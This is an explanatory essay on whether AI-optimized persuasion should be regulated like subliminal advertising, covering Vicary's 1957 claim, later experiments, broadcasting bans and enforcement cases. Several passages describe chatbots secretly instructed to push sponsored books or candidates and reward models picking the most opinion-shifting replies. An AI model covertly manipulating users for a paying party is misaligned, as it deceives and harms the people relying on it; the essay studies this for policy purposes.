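# Should AI-optimized persuasion be regulated like subliminal advertising?

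## What is being compared, and the kinds of rule at issue

Subliminal advertising is the attempt to sell with messages too brief or too faint for the audience to notice. It became a public scare in the late 1950s, after the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing words on a cinema screen had increased sales of popcorn and soda. Time magazine later called his results "highly uncertain", but several countries banned the technique from broadcasting. Those bans are unusual in advertising law because a regulator need only show that a broadcaster used the technique, not that anyone bought anything or came to harm. Quebec banned advertising to young children on similar terms. AI models can now converse with customers, use stored information about them and adjust the pitch during the conversation. The question is whether such persuasion should be regulated in the same way.

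Suppose someone has used a chatbot for a year, and it has stored their diet, budget and complaints about the rent. They ask it what to cook tonight, or which candidate has the better housing policy. The chatbot's company has instructed it to favor a paying brand or a particular candidate, and it does so in its usual helpful tone. The user reads the whole answer but doesn't see the instruction. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagined a similar case, in which a virtual romantic partner suggests a paying restaurant for dinner and, after a televised debate, steers the conversation toward doubts about one of the candidates.

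Part of this already exists. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had added other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan, by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The most important difference from the imagined arrangement is that, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot alter what the chatbot writes, because the ads come from a separate system. OpenAI also says that the ads are labelled and appear apart from the answer, and that it does not accept political ads. However, a user's past chats and stored memories can help to decide which ad appears. Hidden instructions have also been used in an experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly told chatbots to push certain books on people who were choosing one to keep.

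### Persuasion, manipulation and the subliminal

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. The term is neutral, covering both a doctor's case against smoking and a swindler's letter. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in the same broad way and divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, such as the habit of weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, or misrepresents information. To count as manipulation, a message must also be likely to degrade the person's decision-making, so relying on a mental shortcut is not enough by itself.

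Some writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The disagreement is only verbal, but it leaves unclear whether the claim that "AI is persuasive" describes this fairly benign ability or an ability to manipulate people.

Real conversations mix the two kinds of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", which is a problem for anyone who wants to write it into a statute.

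It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one definition that requires it to be, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes open tactics among its examples, such as continual nagging and making it plain that one will sulk if refused. Influence can bypass reason, because the person is unaware of it, or work against reason by stirring up feelings the person is aware of. A subliminal message could only bypass reason, whereas a companion chatbot that sulked whenever its user tried to log off would be working against it, and a rule against hidden influence would not cover the chatbot.

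"Subliminal" has a fairly exact meaning in psychology. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) defines a subliminal stimulus as one that is strong enough to affect a person's behavior (the objective threshold) but not strong enough for the person to be aware of having perceived it (the subjective threshold). To show that a stimulus is subliminal, an experimenter must find that people who report perceiving nothing still behave differently from people who never received it. Subliminal techniques can be benign. In one study the paper describes, faint vibrations in a car seat and seatbelt signaled drivers' energy use, and the data suggested that even those who said they had felt nothing drove more economically.

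By this definition the chatbot's recommendation is not subliminal, since every word of it is on the screen. The same is true of the cases that most trouble Bermúdez and colleagues. For example, Uber told drivers who were about to stop work that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. The drivers could read the message, but they might not have seen why it appeared at that moment. So the comparison with subliminal advertising has to rest on a hidden purpose or a hidden method.

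Two further terms describe what AI adds. Personalization means fitting a message to one recipient using data about them. Bermúdez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook users whom software had classed as introverts saw a make-up ad reading "Beauty doesn't have to shout", while those classed as extroverts saw a line about dancing. A language model can write a new message for each person. The simplest method Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was to add a participant's stated opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Choosing an ad by someone's chat history, as OpenAI does, is a milder form, because the history affects which message appears but not its wording.

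Optimizing for persuasion means training a model, prompting it, or selecting among its outputs to change people's minds or choices as much as possible. A simple way to do this is to instruct the model to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a given reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot produced at least twelve candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This procedure doesn't distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, because the reward model will favor whatever moves people furthest, whether that is sound evidence or a misleading statistic.

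A system optimized for something other than persuasion can still make later persuasion easier. Burtell and Woodside discuss Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot designed to encourage long conversations rather than to change minds. A seller could later use the trust that builds up over those conversations.

### Four kinds of rule

A legislature can restrict persuasion by forbidding a particular technique. In Britain, Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 gives the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, the objective of keeping television and radio free of techniques that influence people "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". This applies regardless of what is advertised or whether the advertisement sells it.

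A rule can instead forbid advertising to a particular audience. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act passed in December 1978 and took effect in April 1980. One section, reproduced by the Government of Canada (1986), prohibits commercial advertising directed at anyone under thirteen. The ban is still in force, and the province's consumer protection agency, the Office de la protection du consommateur, oversees compliance. Even an honest toy advertisement breaks this rule if it is directed at children that young. Bans on a technique and bans on an audience are both categorical bans, meaning that they forbid a whole class of conduct without requiring proof of harm in each case.

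A disclosure rule permits the persuasion but requires a label or warning. OpenAI's "sponsored" label would be an example if a law demanded it. Burtell and Woodside mention another, a European proposal to require AI systems to identify themselves as AI to the people they deal with. They doubt this would help much, since people may still be persuaded by a system they know is AI.

The remaining option is a general standard, such as "no deceptive practices", which an official or a court applies case by case. The same British section contains one, which requires Ofcom to prevent advertising that "may be misleading, harmful or offensive". Someone has to judge each advertisement against that standard, whereas under the ban on hidden techniques, finding the technique is enough to establish a breach. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies this type of standard to deceptive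 advertising. Burtell and Woodside point to a gap in it, since the FTC does not evaluate "puffery", meaning boasts like "this is the best product ever". This is presumably because customers discount such talk from an advertiser, but they might not discount it from an assistant they have trusted for months.

Laws can combine these types. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain techniques, but only when they distort behavior and cause or are likely to cause harm. This makes it much less categorical than the old broadcasting bans.

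### Why the old bans needed no proof of harm

The bans rested on two different justifications. Subliminal messages were banned because the audience cannot notice the influence. While American regulators were looking into the technique, a reporter for Time described a sight "too fleeting to register consciously" and a viewer who would not realize that anyone was selling him beer. People ordinarily protect themselves from advertising by discounting it, changing the channel or arguing back, but they cannot do any of these things in response to a message they have not noticed.

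Young children do perceive the advertisement. The argument in their case is that they cannot recognize its purpose, such as that a cartoon was made to sell them cereal. Larose (2013), in *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky*, gives Quebec's reason a little more loosely, saying that children are easy to influence and cannot always tell reality from fantasy.

Neither justification quite covers the adult with the chatbot, who can read the whole reply and knows what advertising is. This person lacks only one fact, that the recommendation is an advertisement, because someone withheld it. In principle, a label supplies that fact. Disclosure was always a weaker alternative for the audiences of the old bans than it seems to be for adults using chatbots, because a label cannot make an invisible flash visible and does little for a five-year-old who doesn't know what "sponsored" means. This is probably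 the best reason to think the analogy with those bans fails.

Supporters of a ban answer that knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it. Bermúdez and colleagues cite research in which nudges kept working on people who knew about them, and they note that a draft of the European law spoke of techniques that people are "even if aware not able to control or resist". That would be a third justification, and it would need evidence about how adults behave once they have been told about the influence, which neither of the older arguments needed.

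### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to both the old bans and the new proposals: whether the technique works, whether people can notice or resist it, whether lawmakers can define what is banned, and whether anyone can detect violations.

A categorical ban removes the need to prove harm in each case, but lawmakers may still need evidence that the technique has some effect in general. Banning a technique that has no effect protects nobody, although the ban may have few drawbacks, and people who find the practice insulting in itself may want the ban anyway.

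One encouraging result on resistance comes from *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which reports an experiment on twelve language models. A short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), removed the models' tilt toward sponsored products in every case. But a user has to suspect something before typing such a request, and most participants in Salvi and colleagues' study suspected nothing. *Just Ask for a Table* also describes harmful sponsored products as an exception that matters for policy, because user education and comparison sites are unlikely to help there.

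Subliminal messages are hard to define because the same flash can be invisible to one viewer and visible to another, or to the same viewer when less tired. A definition of AI persuasion could cover too much, since, as Burtell and Woodside observe, almost anything might persuade somebody of something. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of Thailand. Burtell and Woodside argue that a ban broad enough to catch all AI persuasion would forbid a large share of AI, and that a narrower one would leave many loopholes.

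A subliminal flash on television goes out to every viewer at once, and an investigator can find it by going through a recording frame by frame. A chatbot's sales instruction is stored on a company's servers, and each customer gets a different conversation. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Some sellers will also have no large company behind them, since anyone with rented computers can run an openly released model with whatever instructions they like.

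### How to read a persuasion experiment

Much of the evidence on the first two questions comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to get the persuasion (the treatment group) or to get something else or nothing (the control group). The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, so a difference between them afterwards is evidence of the persuasion's effect. In a preregistered study, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result later.

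The size of an effect is usually given in percentage points. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people who talked to a chatbot with secret sales instructions chose a sponsored book, against 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page. The difference is 38.8 percentage points, which is also nearly a tripling of the rate.

The headline number compares a chatbot that actively sold sponsored books with a search page that ranked them higher. That ranking seems to have had almost no effect. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people picking at random would have chosen one about 20% of the time, and people using the search page did so 22.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that figure, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, is 18.3% to 26.5%, which includes 20%. The effect of active selling is slightly smaller, at 34.4 points, when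 measured against a different control group, whose chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally.

Studies of opinion use a scale instead of a choice. Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100, and measured the effect as the difference between the average answers of the treatment and control groups after the conversation. Simon puts the typical result at about 10 points, and compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm. An average of ten points might mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. Describing changes in points as percentages causes even more confusion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on giving information, the effect rose from 8.34 points to 10.60, which is a 27% increase in persuasiveness but only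 a bit over two points on the hundred-point scale.

All of these numbers come from experiments in which researchers recruited people to use a chatbot. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is the difficult part of persuasion outside the laboratory, and these experiments skip it. The objection is stronger for a political campaign, which must first find willing listeners, than for a shopping assistant, whose customers come to it with a question.

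## The 1957 cinema experiment and later tests of subliminal messages

On September 12, 1957, James Vicary told a press conference that he had found a way to advertise to people without their noticing. He said he had fitted a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, with a tachistoscope, a projector that can show an image for a tiny fraction of a second. During the film, it flashed the words "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" on the screen for 1/3000th of a second every five seconds. According to Vicary, the trial lasted six weeks and reached 45,699 people, and sales rose by 18.1% for Coca-Cola and 57.5% for popcorn. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, takes these details and results from a history of the affair by Charles Acland.

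Acland thinks the audience figure may have been a "wild estimate", although the numbers are precise enough to have come from sales and admission records. Vokey (2013) points out in *Subliminal Messages* that Vicary never explained why the technique worked three times as well for popcorn as for cola.

The announcement caused the uproar that led to the bans. Senator Charles Potter of Michigan warned his constituents that viewers might want a "Glugg beer" even if they were teetotalers or had always preferred "Glotz ale". His warning combined two different fears. One was that subliminal messages could create a new desire, as in the teetotaler who wants a beer. The other was that they could make people switch brands when they were going to have a drink anyway. Later experiments offer some support for the fear about brand choice and almost none for the fear about new desires.

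### The missing data and the tests of 1958

Advertisers and psychologists asked Vicary for his data, but he never produced any, saying that the details were part of a confidential patent. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, pieced the story together from the trade press. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pressed Vicary for the figures and a full description of his procedure, without success. One of the most detailed accounts at the time appeared in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for junior-high students. Hot weather or a different film might have raised cola sales just as much, so without sales records from comparable weeks or a comparable cinema, nobody could tell whether the flashes had any effect.

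Vokey thinks the flashes were too short to have had any effect. They lasted a third of a millisecond, which he places well below the objective threshold, and he finds no good evidence that messages that weak affect anyone. This argument isn't conclusive by itself, because visibility depends on brightness as well as duration, but the demonstrations gave no reason to doubt it. Vicary's machine sometimes broke down, and when it worked, the audience felt little urge to obey the messages. A member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, said, "I don't think it works."

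Henry Link, the president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged Vicary to a controlled test supervised by an independent research firm. Sales of Coke and popcorn did not change during the test. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran a larger trial in 1958, flashing "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night program. Telephone use did not rise, and nobody called the station. When the broadcaster invited viewers to guess the message, close to five hundred wrote in and none got it right. Almost half of them said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the show, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn and assumed the message was about food.

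In 1962, Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that his company "hadn't done any research, except what was needed for filing for a patent", and that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful". According to Reason, he also called the technique "a gimmick". In a passage reprinted in Fairleigh Dickinson University's *A Congressional Matter*, he added that all he had accomplished was to "put a new word into common usage".

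Accounts differ on how much Vicary admitted. Pratkanis writes that Vicary announced the study was a fabrication, intended to attract customers to a failing business, and Vokey writes that he had "made the whole thing up". Vicary's quoted words are less definite, because he mentioned having a small amount of data. Reports of what the cinema's manager said also conflict. According to the advertising magazine B&T, the manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the experiment had had no impact, which implies that it took place. But the writer Stuart Rogers later interviewed people from the cinema and reported the manager as saying that no such test ever took place. It is probably too late to find out whether Vicary invented the experiment or ran a small one and inflated the results, but the sales figures were unfounded in either case.

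Few people seem to have noticed the retraction. Pratkanis cites surveys in which 41% of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising nine months after the story broke, and 81% by the early 1980s. More than two-thirds of those who had heard of it in the later survey believed it sold products.

### Self-help tapes and the first meta-analysis

Psychologists had known since the nineteenth century that people can take in more than they are aware of. Vokey describes an 1884 experiment in which two researchers, Pierce and Jastrow, tested how well they could distinguish slightly different pressures on their own fingertips. They did better than chance even when they were convinced they were guessing. But guessing correctly in a laboratory is very different from buying a drink because of a hidden instruction. Pratkanis collected more than two hundred academic papers on subliminal processes and found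 no clear evidence in any of them that subliminal messages influence behavior.

By about 1990, American companies were selling about $50 million worth of subliminal self-help tapes a year. Buyers heard classical music or something similar, which manufacturers said masked inaudible sentences such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem." In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, including Pratkanis (1991), tested such tapes on 237 people who wanted the promised benefits.

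The researchers gave some people a memory tape and others a self-esteem tape, but swapped half of the labels, so many people who thought they were improving their memory were listening to self-esteem messages. This separates the effect of the hidden messages from the effect of expecting them to work. In the first run, which Pratkanis describes, volunteers took three memory tests and three self-esteem tests, listened daily for five weeks, and then took the tests again. If the hidden messages worked, people with the real memory tape should have improved more on the memory tests, whatever its label.

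They did not, and those with the self-esteem tape did not gain more in self-esteem either. Across the three runs, everyone's scores rose somewhat on both measures, which Greenwald and colleagues attributed to a general placebo effect. More than a third of the participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label. The Canadian viewers who felt hungry had made much the same mistake. Such mistakes are one reason testimonials are poor evidence for or against hidden influence.

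The result applies to the tapes then on sale. Vokey argues that their messages, like Vicary's flashes, were too weak to affect anyone, and that a stronger signal that people still didn't notice might in principle have an effect.

Advertising experiments had tried various signals, with mixed results. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, counted nine earlier reviews, of which five concluded that subliminal advertising did not work and four that it did or might. A meta-analysis pools the statistics from separate studies instead of counting their conclusions. Trappey included only studies that measured effects on choice, such as which brand people picked or intended to buy, and excluded those that measured only memory or attitudes. He also had to exclude Vicary's experiment, because there were no statistics to pool.

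For each test he calculated an effect size, *d*, which is the exposed group's average minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. He then averaged the effect sizes from 23 tests, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The result was almost zero, at 0.0045, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.06 to 0.07.

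Trappey's abstract gives a different figure, a correlation of 0.0585, which excludes two outliers. He removed them because the 23 results varied more than chance would explain. Both came from one experiment on sexual images hidden in the graphics of advertisements, and both were strongly negative, meaning that people liked the doctored ads less. Without them, the average *d* rises to 0.12, equivalent to that correlation, which he translates into a choice rate of 53% instead of 47%. With all 23 tests included, the same conversion gives a difference of about a fifth of a percentage point.

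An effect of six points would be worth having. Trappey notes that the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.03. But dropping the two worst results while keeping all the good ones favors the technique. His total sample of 3,565 also appears to count many people more than once, because one group of 106 accounts for ten of the tests and another of 425 accounts for four. The studies also used different methods. Some flashed brand names, while others hid pictures in magazine ads, where a careful reader could have found them.

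### Brand names and thirst

The strongest evidence that subliminal advertising can work came ten years later. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, suspected that a hidden brand name would affect only people who already wanted that sort of product. Their first experiment had 61 volunteers, according to Mind Power News' *Subliminal Advertising May Work After All* (2009), which reprints a magazine report. The volunteers had to spot a lower-case b among strings of capital Bs on a screen, while it flashed "Lipton Ice", an iced tea, 25 times for one group and the nonsense string "Npeic Tol" for the other. Afterwards they were asked to imagine choosing between Lipton Ice and a mineral water, and to say how thirsty they were.

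In the Lipton group, thirstier people were more likely to choose the tea, but in the control group they were not. In the second experiment, the researchers gave half of the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty, and the hidden name again affected only the thirsty. Press reports said that about 80% of the thirsty participants exposed to the name chose the tea, compared with 20% of those who were not exposed. That is a very large difference, but the experiment had only 105 participants. If they were divided evenly, each of the four groups had about 26 people, and samples that small often exaggerate an effect.

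The flashes may not have been fully subliminal either. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, note that each lasted 23 milliseconds, around seventy times as long as Vicary's, and that in other experiments some people could identify words shown for only 17 milliseconds. Karremans and colleagues tested awareness by asking a separate set of participants to report the word, but this is hard to do, and someone who fails may still have seen part of it.

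Bermeitinger and colleagues designed their own test to be stricter. Their 64 participants played a computer game while the logo of an invented brand of dextrose pills appeared for 10 milliseconds at a time, each flash followed by a jumbled picture to keep the image from lingering. During breaks, players could eat from two bowls of pills, one with the flashed logo and one with a different logo. After the game, the researchers tested how well each player could tell the two logos apart. Only tired players ate more of the flashed brand. This experiment was better than the original in most respects, and it measured what people ate instead of what they said they would drink. However, the researchers also flashed the German word for "concentration" throughout the game to strengthen the need that the pills were supposed to meet, which no ordinary advertisement would do.

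Other studies found more limits. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, reported that a hidden "Red Bull" slightly raised people's preference for the drink on average, but not among those who scored low on sensation seeking, the taste for novel and intense experiences. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that a hidden brand name affected what thirsty people chose in a simulated shop, but not when they chose fifteen minutes after the flashes.

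The largest of these attempts failed. In a 2024 conference poster, *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge described an experiment with 230 people in which some results hinted at an effect. A second experiment made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, which should have been the ideal condition, but found no effect on their choices. Karremans and colleagues had fewer participants in their entire second experiment.

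No recent meta-analysis seems to have pooled all of these results. *Subliminal Priming* (Elgendi et al., 2018), a review of the wider subject, covers advertising briefly and finds the studies contradictory. It is not a very reliable guide, because it presents Vicary's sales figures as a real result and treats the Lipton experiment as confirming it.

The effect may also seem limited to certain people because researchers have treated failed replications as evidence of when it occurs. This has happened in research on "priming", which means exposing someone to a word or image that may affect what they do next. One famous claim was that reading words about old age made people walk more slowly. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), when later studies did not reproduce that result, social psychologists published them as discoveries about when the effect occurs rather than as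 failures. Independent preregistered studies have since largely failed to find it. The findings that subliminal messages work "only if thirsty", "only if tired" or "only if sensation-seeking" could be of the same sort. But Karremans and colleagues deliberately made people thirsty in their second experiment, so they did not stumble on thirst while searching the data, and Bermeitinger and colleagues found the same pattern with a different need. The failure with 146 thirsty people still counts heavily against the subliminal studies.

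### Tilting a choice and creating a wish

If the positive results are real, it is probably because seeing a brand name, even without being aware of it, makes the brand slightly easier to think of for a short time. This gives the brand a small advantage among thirsty people, who are already looking for something to drink, but makes no difference to people who aren't thirsty.

Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, had found the same dependence with words about thirst instead of a brand name. The hidden words made a visible advertisement more persuasive, but only to people who were thirsty. Veltkamp, Aarts and Custers (2007), in *On the Emergence of Deprivation-reducing Behaviors*, describe such priming as turning "deprivation into motivation", so on their account a person must already be deprived for it to work.

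The advantage also fades quickly. Researchers commonly assume that an unconscious stimulus stops affecting behavior within a few hundred milliseconds, but Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, found that the effect can last longer. They flashed familiar logos, such as McDonald's, for 17 milliseconds and then asked people whether a string of letters was a real word. When the string was that brand's name, people answered 55 milliseconds faster if it appeared a third of a second after the logo, and 26 milliseconds faster if it appeared after five seconds. A barely visible logo can therefore help people recognize a brand name slightly faster several seconds later, but faster recognition does not make them hungry.

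So the flashes might at most lead Potter's ale drinker to order the other brand, and only if he was about to order something and had seen them within the last few minutes. They would not lead the teetotaler to order ale. Cinemas are among the more promising places for the technique, since some of the audience will be thirsty and drinks are close by. Someone watching television at home would usually reach a shop well over fifteen minutes after seeing the flashes.

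A hidden stimulus can sometimes create a preference. Muscarella and colleagues describe an experiment in which masked symbols signaled whether pressing a button would win or lose a pound. Participants came to favor the winning symbols without being aware of them, and later rated them as more pleasant. They learned this preference through repeated wins and losses of money that they could see, which a message telling people to drink Coca-Cola does not provide.

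People may be able to defend themselves against a message they cannot see. In research by Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues (2013), warning people about the hidden messages protected them from the influence, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. The link between the warning and the choice was obvious in that experiment, so a general notice at the start of an evening's television might do much less. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that disclosure is useless against subliminal advertising, since a warning can apparently make people more careful about the choice that follows.

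Nearly all of this research compares a hidden message with no message. Messaris points out that studies of subliminal advertising have not tested whether a hidden message works better than the same message shown openly, which is the alternative an advertiser would normally consider. The nearest evidence he finds concerns product placement, in which companies pay to have their goods appear in films or games. An experiment with a specially made video game found that obvious placements were easier to remember than subtle ones and did not make the product less appealing. He sees little evidence that advertisers have gained anything by being covert.

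The effect that alarmed the public in 1957, in which messages flashed on a cinema screen sent crowds out to buy popcorn, was not real. Later researchers reported a small advantage for one brand over another among people who already want that kind of product and are about to choose, but the largest attempt to reproduce this result found no effect.

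## The bans on subliminal broadcasting and their enforcement

In late 1957, the FCC was not sure it could stop subliminal advertising. Some of the people who complained feared that the technique might "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies. The commission's chairman, John Doerfer, told members of Congress that the law forbade the FCC to censor broadcasts, although it could consider a station's advertising when deciding whether to renew its license. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), a trade magazine, reported that he also doubted whether the FCC had complete jurisdiction.

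Meanwhile, several stations were trying the technique. WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, ran a message every eleven seconds asking viewers to write in if they had seen it. According to Broadcasting Telecasting, a Minneapolis radio station, WCCO, inserted very quiet "Phantom Spots" into music and pauses to promote its own programs, while KLTI in Longview, Texas, was selling a similar service. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a 1982–83 law-review note by Schiller, describes a 1958 test in Bloomington, Indiana, in which two university researchers superimposed the faint words "Watch Frank Edwards" on the nightly movie and later added a hidden message for a commercial product.

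### The rules in order

The first American rule came from an industry trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, which amended its television code in 1958 to prohibit messages "below the threshold of normal awareness". The ban covered information of any kind and did not require evidence that anyone had received the message or acted on it. However, it applied only to stations that had joined the code, and the main penalty was losing the right to display the code's seal. The association gave up the code in the early 1980s, after the Justice Department brought an antitrust challenge to the code's limits on advertising time.

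In Britain, the Television Act 1964 prohibited programs and advertisements on commercial television from using technical devices that exploited the possibility of influencing viewers who were not fully aware of what had been done, whether through "images of very brief duration" or any other means. Ofcom's broadcasting code (2019) keeps most of this wording but replaces technical devices with "techniques" and also covers radio. A separate code for broadcast advertisements bans very brief images and any other technique likely to influence consumers without their full awareness. Ofcom can fine broadcasters that break its code or, in serious cases, revoke their licenses.

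The phrase "exploits the possibility" means that the regulator doesn't have to show that the message influenced any viewer. A broadcaster might argue that a flash too weak to affect anybody exploits no possibility, but that would be an awkward defense for one that had inserted the flash on purpose. The words "or fully aware" extend the rule beyond what psychologists call subliminal messages. They cover, for example, a message that a viewer notices as a flicker but can't read, because the viewer isn't fully aware of what has occurred.

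Australia and Canada wrote similar rules, and neither country required proof that a message had worked. Australia's code for commercial television used the American phrase but extended it to messages "below or near" the threshold, so a broadcaster could not defend a message by showing that a few viewers had read it. Canada's broadcasting regulations prohibited advertising that used a "subliminal device", which they defined by the audience's lack of awareness.

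The FCC declared in a public notice on January 24, 1974, that subliminal broadcasts were contrary to the public interest. It explained, "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive." This reasoning removes any need to prove an effect, but it makes the broadcaster's intention important, which caused difficulty in a later case. The commission never turned the notice into a detailed regulation. The entry on subliminal perception in the federal broadcasting rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, only refers readers to the 1974 notice and a 1977 information bulletin.

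The European Union's rule is the shortest. Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive provides that commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques", which bans the technique without any test of effect or harm. Unlike the British wording, it doesn't cover party political broadcasts or a hidden message in a drama. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains that the European Commission has since described such techniques as stimuli "too brief or subtle to be noticed", in guidelines on a different law.

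### The cases

The best-known American case began just before Christmas in 1973, when several television stations showed a commercial for a children's memory game called "Hüsker Dü?". Someone had inserted frames with the words "Get it". The FCC and the FTC received complaints, and the company behind the commercial, the Premium Corporation of America, withdrew it voluntarily. An advertising-industry representative later told a federal hearing that the company had blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at a production house in Minneapolis. Schiller reports no fine, and the FCC could not easily have punished a station under a policy it had not yet announced. The main official response was the notice the FCC issued a few weeks later.

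In the 1980s, the FCC admonished a Texas radio station for broadcasting subliminal messages, which by most accounts urged listeners to stop smoking. An admonishment is a formal reprimand that carries no fine, although the FCC can take it into account later. If those accounts are right, this is the clearest example of a categorical ban being enforced, because the station was at fault only for its method, and hardly anyone considers quitting smoking harmful.

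The largest investigation concerned a commercial that the Republican National Committee ran during the 2000 presidential campaign. It attacked Al Gore's plan for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. As the narrator said "bureaucrats decide", the last four letters of "bureaucrats", "RATS", filled a single frame. According to PBS (2000), the word appeared for a thirtieth of a second in capitals larger than any other word in the commercial. The commercial had aired for two weeks before the Gore campaign drew attention to it. The Republicans then withdrew it, a day before its run was due to end.

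Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, asked the FCC to investigate. George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, said that he accepted the admaker's assurance that no subliminal message was intended, and that one frame out of 900 hardly made a conspiracy, according to CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC*. The FCC wrote to 217 television stations that might have shown the commercial, asking whether their executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had broadcast it, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*. In March 2001 its Enforcement Bureau dismissed the senators' request, as listed in the FCC's *Daily Digest* (2001), and no one was sanctioned.

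This case shows the limits of a ban that applies only to broadcasters. The FCC licenses stations, but not political parties or the people who make their advertisements, so the party that supplied the frame was outside its reach. A station that had not noticed the frame could hardly have intended to deceive anyone. According to the FCC's public manual, stations also may not censor advertisements paid for by candidates or their authorized organizations. If Bush's own campaign had bought the commercial, a station that did spot the frame might have been legally unable to cut it.

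A complaint about printed material also failed. Wilson Bryan Key, a popular writer who believed that advertisers routinely hid the word "sex" in pictures, reported finding it in the campaign literature of nearly every candidate for a congressional seat in Virginia. One candidate complained to the state's election commission, which refused to accept the complaint. The refusal was probably wise, given that Key once objected to hidden sexual imagery he saw in an unaltered photograph of a martini glass on the cover of one of his own books.

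### Why the bans were cheap to keep

In 1957, the FCC's engineers noticed that television was poorly suited to Vicary's method. They thought the shortest image a television signal could carry lasted about a thirtieth of a second, far longer than his flashes. A flash on television therefore takes up a frame or so, and anyone with a recording can stop there and read the word. A dispute can then be about the still picture instead of what the audience perceived. Hidden sounds are also fairly easy to find, because an investigator can amplify them or slow them down.

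Investigators can find flashed messages, which account for the best-known television cases, by checking a recording frame by frame, but this works much less well for faint images. According to Schiller, by the early 1980s a low-intensity beam could superimpose words on an entire film, and slow playback would not reveal them. A report prepared for a senator concluded that such messages "cannot be isolated". Digital tools that raise an image's contrast have probably made that conclusion out of date, but someone would still have to suspect a broadcast before examining it.

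There were also few broadcasters to supervise, and each needed a license. To find out who had shown the "RATS" commercial in a country of more than 280 million people, the FCC had to send only 217 letters. Stations must apply periodically to renew their licenses, and a member of the public can object by letter, so a station owner would have had little reason to risk a valuable license for a few flashes of a brand name.

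Advertisers gave up very little, since they could still show the same brand name openly for thirty seconds and, as Messaris found, researchers had not shown that hiding it worked better. Regulators kept "subliminal" close to its literal meaning, so the bans did not cover jingles, attractive actors or exaggerated promises. Schiller uses the word much more loosely, applying it to cigarette jingles that people absorb without paying attention and to trademarks that resemble a competitor's. A ban on all of this would have affected most of the advertising industry, which would presumably have fought it.

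### Compliance or a dead letter

Such a short list of cases could mean that broadcasters obeyed the rules. It could also mean that nobody enforced them.

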